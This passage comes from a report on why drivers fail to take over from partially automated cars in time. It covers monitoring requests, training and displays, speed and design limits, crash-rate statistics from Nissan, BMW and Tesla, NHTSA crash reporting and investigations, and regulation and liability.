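| Hands on the wheel | 0.4 s before the takeover request | 2.6 s after it |
| First braking, after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

Drivers looked up 1.85 seconds after the monitoring request on average, and always within four seconds. They braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the system with monitoring requests. Lu and colleagues calculate that the 0.44-second gain in braking time takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed in hard braking.

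On a final drive, the car gave a monitoring request but no takeover request when the pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them, despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had relied on getting a takeover request, although the researchers had told everyone that it would come only if the car detected the event. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had the last time pedestrians stepped out and the car gave a takeover request. Because the sample was small, the true share of drivers who would crash could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. Monitoring requests therefore seem to reduce inattention, but some drivers still rely on the car to prompt them, as in Gothenburg.

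They also help only where a possible failure can be predicted. Lu and colleagues propose triggering them with satellite positioning, detailed maps and traffic data, which can show junctions, crossings and roadworks. Such data might have included the Philadelphia work zone, but not the Honda on a straight motorway in San Antonio unless someone had reported it in time.

Marking more places would cover more hazards but produce more requests that require no action. In the experiment, pedestrians appeared at two of every five crossings. If a real car gave ten requests an hour and the driver had to act after one in a thousand, she would go 100 hours on average between requests that required action. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Tijerina and others in which drivers relied less on frequent notices that rarely needed a response.

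The timing of the notice is also a compromise. In Lu (2020), *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, people watched short clips of traffic and then reconstructed the scene. Their knowledge of how many cars were around them stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing. In a second experiment, even people who watched a nine-second hazard clip chose the right manoeuvre only 75% of the time. This suggests drivers need at least seven seconds' notice. But if the notice comes too early, they may stop watching again. In 7 of 68 cases, drivers had already gone back to their game when the takeover request sounded. Wandtner's thesis on automated driving also found that advance notice helped drivers manage their other tasks.

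Lu and colleagues designed their request to monitor the road for Level 3 cars that temporarily need supervision. Level 2 drivers should be watching all the time, so asking them to start could imply that they may stop when the request ends. A message that names the danger and the likely action, such as "roadworks ahead, be ready to brake", would avoid this.

### Whether knowing the limits helps

In *Should I take over* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether knowing what the car cannot do helps drivers step in when it matters. The 28 participants watched videos of city driving from the seat of a simulator. One group had received information about the car's functions and limits, of the kind found in an owner's manual, and the other had received none. Everyone pressed a button whenever they felt the car could no longer cope and they would take over. The information did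 not appear to help participants decide correctly when to take over.

Training can teach drivers more about a system without clearly improving their decisions. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 people each. They compared lessons with and without feedback, videos with sessions in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Every kind of training improved people's knowledge, especially training with feedback. But simulator tests found no evidence that any of it made people better at switching the system off where it would not work reliably. Some groups responded faster in particular comparisons, but not consistently. With only about 15 to 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit.

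The emphasis of training may matter more than how much it covers. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and Donmez used a simulator to compare drivers taught about the system's limits, drivers taught about their own responsibilities, and untrained drivers. When nothing on the road indicated a coming event, drivers taught about their responsibilities took fewer glances of three seconds or longer at another task than either other group. Drivers taught about the system's limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers.

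That result is a reason not to assume that more knowledge makes drivers readier. One possible explanation is that drivers who have learned a list of limits first try to work out whether the situation is on it. They may also feel prepared and relax. In an earlier comparison, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), the same training was no better at changing beliefs than the other approach. Both lowered trust in situations the system might not handle and left people with similar knowledge. Interviews in DeGuzman's thesis (2023) suggest that dwelling on limits may also put newcomers off using the systems.

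Training can also increase overtrust. Automotive Fleet describes an AAA Foundation study in which 90 people drove the same car after hearing one of two introductions. Half heard an upbeat account of what "AutonoDrive" could do and how convenient it was. The other half heard about the same system under the name "DriveAssist", with more about its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system, sometimes too much. The experiment changed the name and the training together, so it cannot show how much the name contributed.

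An assessor can find out whether a course improves readiness or only confidence by running the forecast-and-surprise test with trained and untrained drivers. If the trained drivers forecast faster responses but do not respond faster, the course has made them more overconfident.

#### Displays in the car

*Mental models and driver takeover in automated vehicles* (Nasser, Morrison and Wiggins, 2025) reviews 38 studies of how drivers' understanding of automation relates to how well they take over control. Nasser told Downes that the evidence favours easy-to-interpret displays that continuously show the system's status and limits. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect people to take a course when they buy a car. A display reaches everyone who drives the car, including those who borrow or rent it.

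The main drawback of a continuous display, as Lu and colleagues point out, is that it takes attention and drivers may ignore it when they are busy with something else. They also cite a simulator study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath in which a symbol appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time to spare when the automation failed.

A display of uncertainty cannot help if the car does not detect a hazard, or detects it as late as the Ford in Philadelphia did. But Ford knew that its cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles at high speeds, and the car could have displayed that limit whenever it applied. This might correct overtrust in the car, but it would probably not change a driver who already knows the limit and believes she will look up in time.

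#### Practice with failures

Drivers could instead experience a failure under safe conditions. Zhang, Kim and Brennan's review includes a 2012 study in which Koustanaï and others examined a collision warning system. Drivers who practised in a simulator understood the system better and behaved more safely than those who only read a manual, though they also trusted it more.

Experiencing even one event can speed up a driver's response to the next. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, drivers who received monitoring requests started braking about a quarter of a second sooner at the second set of pedestrians than at the first. But both events came in a single session, so the result does not show that a driver would respond faster to a different failure a year later.

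Everyday driving gives people some practice in handling failures, but little with the rare ones. Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite AAA road tests in which five Level 2 systems had problems about once every 8 miles (13 km), and 73% of those problems involved lane keeping. Drivers therefore learn to correct the steering, but they almost never have to brake for a stationary vehicle that the car has ignored.

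Practice could also address overconfidence directly if the trainer recorded each driver's prediction of her response time and then showed her the actual time. A driver who expected to respond in 1.5 seconds but took 4.2 would have evidence that she had overestimated her own ability, which a lesson on radar cannot give her. This approach needs testing before anyone relies on it, because a driver who narrowly avoids the obstacle might remember avoiding it rather than how long she took to respond.

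### Reducing the harm when the driver fails

Lower speeds give every driver more time, whatever the reason for a late response. If a hazard becomes visible at distance $D$, a driver travelling at speed $v$ who can brake at rate $a$ has to start braking within

$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example of a stopped vehicle visible at 200 metres, with braking at 8 metres per second squared. The share of drivers who respond too late comes from the earlier invented distribution of response times, which has a mean of 2.7 seconds.

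| Speed | Time to start braking | Drivers too late | Time to cover 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 3.3 s | 26% | 46 min |
| 120 km/h | 3.9 s | 15% | 50 min |
| 100 km/h | 5.5 s | 4% | 60 min |
| 80 km/h | 7.6 s | Under 1% | 75 min |

Slowing from 120 to 100 km/h gives the driver about 1.5 seconds more for every hazard, including those the car has not detected. That is over three times what the monitoring request saved in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The real benefit would probably be smaller than in the table, because drivers tend to use some of the extra time and the invented distribution assumes a takeover request.

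The lower speed limit adds ten minutes per 100 km, and a car travelling well below the speed of the surrounding traffic can itself be a hazard. Some drivers would switch the system off to go faster, which would defeat the limit, but they would then be steering and controlling the speed themselves. A designer could reduce the delay by applying a lower limit only at night, in work zones or where the view ahead is short.

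#### Where the system works

Restricting a system to suitable roads removes some hazards, such as pedestrian crossings and oncoming traffic. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a United Nations regulation that confines one kind of Level 3 system to roads such as those with controlled access and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original rule also limited the system to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safer state when the driver does not take over.

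Designers of Level 2 systems could borrow the principle that a car may go faster only if it can do more when the driver fails to respond. For example, a carmaker might limit the system to the highest speed from which emergency braking can reliably stop the car before it hits a stationary vehicle.

Strict limits on where these systems can operate are unpopular. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions. Drivers must also take over at each boundary, such as a tunnel or roadworks. A planned handover is safer than a failure without warning, but drivers may find frequent handovers annoying. Restrictions also protect only against the hazards they exclude. Both BlueCruise crashes, for example, happened on roads that Ford had approved.

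#### Emergency braking and controlled stops

Keeping emergency braking on whenever partial automation is in use has little downside for an attentive driver, apart from occasional false braking. It protects overconfident and distracted drivers equally because it does not depend on the driver's response. But emergency braking was on in both BlueCruise crashes and did not brake the car. A designer therefore has to show that it works at the speeds the system allows, in darkness as well as daylight, before relying on it in place of the driver.

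A car can also intervene in the steering. In *Identifying Driver Drowsiness and Preventing Lane Departures under Partial Driving Automation*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki propose a system for hands-on driving. When the system expects the driver's input to take the car out of its lane, it applies part of the steering needed to keep the car in. This could help when a drowsy driver pulls on the wheel, but not when there is an obstacle in the lane.

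If the driver stays unresponsive, the car can stop itself. From 120 km/h, a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres, so this measure suits a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, rather than one who looks up three seconds late. Other Level 2 cars may fail to detect a stationary car in a live lane, so designers should try to make the car stop on the hard shoulder.

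Overconfidence has the fewest direct remedies of the four causes in the table. A designer who cannot correct it can still make it less dangerous by giving drivers more time to respond and having the car act when they do not.

| Measure | Main cause addressed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative steering | Inattention | Limited: owners' stated intentions and a small simulator study |
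| Centring only while the driver steers | Inattention | Very weak: the steering effort of six drivers |
| Monitoring request | Inattention, at places the car can identify | Moderate: faster braking in a simulator, but 3 of 38 drivers crashed when no takeover request followed |
| Continuous display of status and limits | Overtrust | Limited: favoured by the Macquarie review, but drivers may ignore it |
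| Teaching the system's limits | Overtrust | Good for knowledge, poor for decisions, with slower takeovers in one experiment |
| Teaching the driver's responsibility | Inattention | Limited: fewer long glances in one simulator experiment |
| Practice with staged failures | Overtrust | Limited: faster responses within the same session |
| Showing drivers their forecast and actual response | Overconfidence | Untested proposal |
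| Lower maximum speed | Too little time | Strong on the physics, uncertain on how drivers would adapt |
| Limits on where the system works | Overtrust | Limited: removes known hazards, but both BlueCruise crashes were on approved roads |
| Emergency braking that stays on | Too little time | Depends on speed and detection: did not brake in either BlueCruise crash |
| Controlled stop | Prolonged inattention | Rests on engineering reasoning: too slow for sudden hazards |

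## Judging the effect on crashes and knowing the rules

The best-controlled comparison of crash rates so far found large benefits from emergency braking and related features, and little sign that partial automation adds to them. But it lacked data on whether the system was on when a car crashed, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. United Nations rules used in Europe set requirements that partial automation must meet before sale, and China has drafted its own rules. The United States has no performance standard and relies on finding defects after cars are sold.

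### Comparing like with like

To calculate a crash rate, an assessor needs to know how far people drove with the system on, and on what kind of road. The invented figures in this table show what can go wrong when the assessor doesn't know the kind of road.

| Road | Distance with the system on | Crashes | Distance driven manually | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 90 million km | 54 | 30 million km | 15 |
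| City | 10 million km | 24 | 70 million km | 140 |
| Total | 100 million km | 78 | 100 million km | 155 |

With the system on, the cars crash 20% more often per kilometre both on motorways and in cities. They still crash half as often overall, but only because drivers mostly use the system on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

Differences between drivers, as well as between roads, can distort crash comparisons. People who pay for partial automation may be older or more careful than those who don't, and any driver may switch it off when heavy rain starts. A carmaker could deal with both problems by releasing a new system to a randomly chosen half of its compatible cars six months before the rest, then comparing all crashes per kilometre in the two halves, whether or not the system was on. This would also count crashes just after a driver switches the system off, and any harm from drivers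 getting out of practice.

Both groups need the same emergency braking. Otherwise the comparison will credit partial automation with crashes that the brakes prevented by themselves.

The crash rates being compared also need to use the same definition of a crash. Airbags fire in 18% of police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes. If a carmaker counts only airbag crashes for its own cars but all police-reported crashes for other cars, its cars will look 5.6 times as safe as they are. The definition also has to specify how long after the system switches off a crash still counts against it. A five-second limit would leave out 12 of the 55 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail that followed an accidental switch-off.

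Serious crashes are rare, so a fair comparison of driving with and without the system takes a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes, an assessor needs enough driving to produce about 350 crashes without the system and 280 with it. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so comparing fatal crashes would take about 35 billion miles with the system and as many without it. Comparing minor crashes is faster, but the result may be misleading about serious ones if the system prevents bumps in slow traffic and causes a few more crashes at full speed.

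### What the Nissan and BMW records show

IIHS (2024) summarised the two studies that provide the clearest evidence. Both covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. In 2021, IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), analysed insurance claims for these cars and for Minis. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then analysed crashes that police in 17 US states had recorded between 2013 and 2022.

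HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further benefit. BMWs and Minis with the warning and braking features had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

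Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that partial automation could not prevent, so HLDI might have missed a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes, and separated motorway-type roads from others. The results at first seemed to favour partial automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower with warning and braking, 54% lower when adaptive cruise control was added, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist. The rate with ProPILOT Assist was therefore about 17% lower than with adaptive cruise control, warning and braking.

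But the apparent benefit was the same on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph (60 km/h), its lane centring works only when there is a car ahead to follow. Something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Cicchino identified headlights as a likely explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

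For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had more advanced emergency braking. Neither lane departure prevention alone nor its combination with partial automation had a significant effect. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

That is a fair description of the evidence for a benefit, but it makes the technology sound more harmless than these studies can show. Neither could tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and IIHS says most drivers use it only occasionally. Suppose drivers use it for a share $u$ of the driving in which these crashes happen, and it multiplies their risk by $r$ while it is on. The car's overall crash rate then changes by a factor of

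$$1 + u(r - 1)$$

If drivers use the system 20% of the time and it halves their risk, the overall rate falls by 10%. If it raises their risk by 30%, the overall rate rises by only 6%. A study of a few car models could easily miss either change, particularly if better headlights offset it.

The cars were also between five and eleven years old when the results came out. Newer systems detect more and fail less often, but they also allow hands-free driving, and drivers may relax more as failures become rarer. The old results are therefore a poor guide to whether a current system is safer or more dangerous. Still, given those results, anyone who advertises a current system as a safety feature should have to show that it improves safety. The NTSB interprets the results similarly, saying that any additional benefit has to be weighed against the risk of drivers disengaging.

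### Testing a carmaker's own figures

Tesla's published figures look far more favourable. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that driving with Autopilot was nine times as safe as average driving and more than six times as safe as driving a Tesla manually.

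The comparison with the US average fails most of the tests above. It compares newer cars that have emergency braking with a national fleet in which many cars are old and lack it. The US average covers all roads, whereas drivers have mostly used Autopilot on motorways. Tesla counts its crashes from signals that an airbag or another active restraint has deployed, while the national figure comes from government statistics.

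It is better to compare Teslas using the system with Teslas driven manually, because the cars are similar, they all have emergency braking, and Tesla counts crashes the same way in both groups. The groups still differ in the roads driven and in when drivers choose to use the system. With the manual crash rates and mix of roads in the invented table, a system that made no difference would look 2.4 times as safe as manual driving. Roads alone may therefore not explain a sixfold gap.

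Some of the rest could come from drivers taking over when the road gets difficult. If they crash more than five seconds after taking over, Tesla counts it as a crash without Autopilot. Some could also be a real benefit. Nobody outside the company can work out how much, because the quarterly figures do not break down distance and crashes by road, weather and time since the last switch-off.

A buyer who is shown figures like these could ask the carmaker for four things:

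1. Crashes and distance on the same motorways, with the system on and off.
2. A count of crashes up to 30 seconds after a switch-off, the period used in the US reporting order.
3. Results for the same drivers before and after they got the system.
4. Separate results for each major software version, since an average over several years may describe a system that no longer exists.

### What the US reporting order captures

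Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes. According to the NTSB, the order covers a crash involving a Level 2 car if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing to be towed away. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report such a crash after learning of it.

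The order has helped NHTSA find patterns. Crash reports contributed to all its current inquiries into Tesla and comma.ai. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about, and companies differ greatly in how they learn of them.

| Carmaker | Level 2 crashes reported, July 2021 to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Two other makers | 99 and 60 |
| Eight makers | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine makers | Fewer than 10 each |

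Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports. The NTSB thinks the gap between Tesla and other manufacturers is too large to be explained by differences between their systems alone. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and this data was the source for 83% of its reports. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had fired. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB about a month later.

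More than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, had lane centring. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses some crashes involving partially automated cars. Ranking carmakers by their number of reports would make those that look hardest for crashes appear worse.

Even Tesla's crash count may be incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, to examine whether reports met the order's requirements.

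Reports under the order also don't include the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. A report also doesn't show that the automation was to blame. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A simple count of crashes in which the system had recently been in use would not distinguish this one from a crash in which the system itself drove the car into a stopped lorry.

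The public can see even less. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that federal records of these crashes contained redactions. Without the description of a crash, a reader cannot tell whether the driver had time to respond.

The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that the order covers. No federal rule requires cars to record whether partial automation was on, and the data from both BlueCruise crashes were incomplete. The module that should have stored BlueCruise data did not capture the San Antonio crash, and in Philadelphia it kept only the last two seconds.

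Carmakers and consumer groups disagree about the burden of reporting crashes. In a comment to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) supported the agency's proposal to extend the order for three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the burden on manufacturers will grow. NHTSA expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, which the Alliance considers too low an estimate. The average up to the end of 2025 was about 640 a year. Automatic notification might reduce the work of finding crashes, but it would also reveal more of them. A rise in reports would not show that the systems had become more dangerous, because the number of cars with them is also rising.

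### Current US investigations

NHTSA's defect investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation. If the agency finds enough cause for concern, it moves on to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Two of the current investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Tesla system that also drives on city streets. Tesla classes it as Level 2, despite the name.

| Subject | Stage and date | Covers | Reported when that stage began |
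|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | Engineering analysis, March 2026 | 3.2 million cars | 9 crashes, 1 death |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | Preliminary evaluation, October 2025 | 2.9 million cars | 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, 23 injuries |
| comma.ai's openpilot | Preliminary evaluation, September 2026 | 30,000 devices | 5 crashes, 3 deaths, 11 injuries |

A recall over the visibility problem was still a possibility when the Associated Press described both Tesla investigations in July 2026. NHTSA was also investigating Ford's BlueCruise. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* reported in March that a preliminary inquiry into the two fatal crashes had led to a further inquiry.

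#### Glare, dust and late warnings

FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when visibility is too poor for them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software did not detect common problems such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver who expects a warning when the camera is blinded therefore gets none, when glare may be making it hard for her to see too. Earlier alerts may have led her to expect one. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know which cars had received the update. It is examining six more incidents that may be related.

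#### When even an attentive driver may be too late

The second investigation raises the question of whether a driver who is watching could respond at all; most research on readiness assumes the driver could. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that drove through red lights or turned into oncoming lanes. Some of the lane changes appeared to leave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

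At least some of the cars that ran red lights seem to have stopped completely first. If a car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it has moved 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. A driver watching the light could probably stop it before it reached crossing traffic, but a driver who picked up her phone because the car was standing still might not look up until she was in the middle of the junction. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

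The number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01*. Publicity may account for some of the increase. NHTSA asked for the monthly distance driven with FSD engaged and not engaged. For each crash, it also asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes alerts, the system's estimate of the driver's attention, and the driver's inputs. Tesla has to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

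Those data are close to what an assessor would want for any Level 2 car. With them, the assessor could separate crashes in which the driver was not ready from crashes in which no driver could have been ready. Better monitoring might prevent the first kind, but preventing the second requires the car to behave differently or signal what it is about to do.

#### Automation added after purchase

The comma.ai investigation concerns devices that owners install in cars they already have. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes, cars running the company's openpilot software hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes. The crashes closely resemble the events that Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore and that drivers near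 Gothenburg watched without acting.

The number of crashes per vehicle is about 60 times as high in the comma.ai investigation, which has five crashes, as in the visibility investigation, which has nine. This doesn't mean that openpilot is 60 times as dangerous, because the two investigations cover different kinds of crash over different periods, and neither figure accounts for distance driven.

Responsibility is also harder to trace when owners can change the software. In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle. Comma.ai reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. Lambert searched NHTSA's public data for the five crash reports and found only four.

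### Rules in the United States, Europe and China

The United States has no performance standard for partial automation. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, which include a new one for emergency braking but none for lane centring, driver monitoring or the two working together. A carmaker can therefore sell a Level 2 system without showing any regulator how drivers respond when it fails. If the system proves unsafe, NHTSA can seek a recall, but it first has to find the problem in crash reports that are probably incomplete.

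In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it can be sold. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if the driver is not. Carmakers must also guard against foreseeable misuse, avoid misleading descriptions of the system, and report on its safety once it is in use. Under the original version, drivers were expected to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments in 2025 made it possible to approve systems that allow hands-free driving on motorways or start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves.

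Drivers of two cars approved under Regulation 171 may therefore have to do different things. A company buying cars should ask which version of the regulation applies to each model, and whether an update could later make it hands-free. The global regulation that the UN forum approved in June 2026 does not replace these rules, because it covers Level 3 and above.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reported that a Swedish transport authority was recommending a vote against the Europe-wide release of FSD unless Tesla disabled the system's ability to exceed speed limits. This restriction would give drivers more time to respond, as it would have in Philadelphia if the car had recognised the work zone's speed limit.

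China moved towards binding rules after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The car's driver assistance had been in control shortly before the crash. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2. The draft covers driver monitoring and tests of how the car handles set situations, and the ministry proposed to apply it to new models from 2027. In July 2026, Reuters still described Chinese regulators as considering tighter oversight, so carmakers should design to the final text rather than the draft.

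| | Approval before sale | Standard for Level 2 | Hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, carmakers certify their own cars | None | No federal rule against it |
| Europe | Yes | UN Regulation 171 | On motorways, under the 2025 amendments |
| China | Yes | Draft mandatory standard from September 2025 | Draft requires checks on hands and gaze |

### Who answers for overreliance

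Carmakers have long argued that the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided that the driver's responsibility did not clear Tesla of liability for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S with Autopilot on was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend.

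The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on him and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The driver testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to brake for an obstacle. This is overtrust in the car, and the jury did not have to decide whether he was also overconfident that he could look up in time. The verdict does not bind other courts, and another jury could decide differently, but it shows that a carmaker can owe damages even when the driver was plainly distracted and had overridden part of the system. A manufacturer that has evidence of how drivers misuse its cars and has not acted on it should probably expect a jury to see that evidence.

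California's case against Tesla concerned the company's marketing rather than any particular crash. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026, the department said Tesla had made the changes and would avoid the suspension.

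The decision did not establish that the names had caused drivers to look away, and the best experiment on the subject changed the name and the training together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the survey that Reuters reported, which a brake manufacturer paid for, two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists thought advertising overstated what these systems could do. The survey collected the specialists' opinions and did not measure drivers.

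NHTSA has nevertheless started to treat marketing as relevant to safety. Lambert reports that when the agency opened its investigation of comma.ai, it quoted the company's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and its claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. Comma.ai's fine print, however, requires the driver to be alert and ready to take over at all times.
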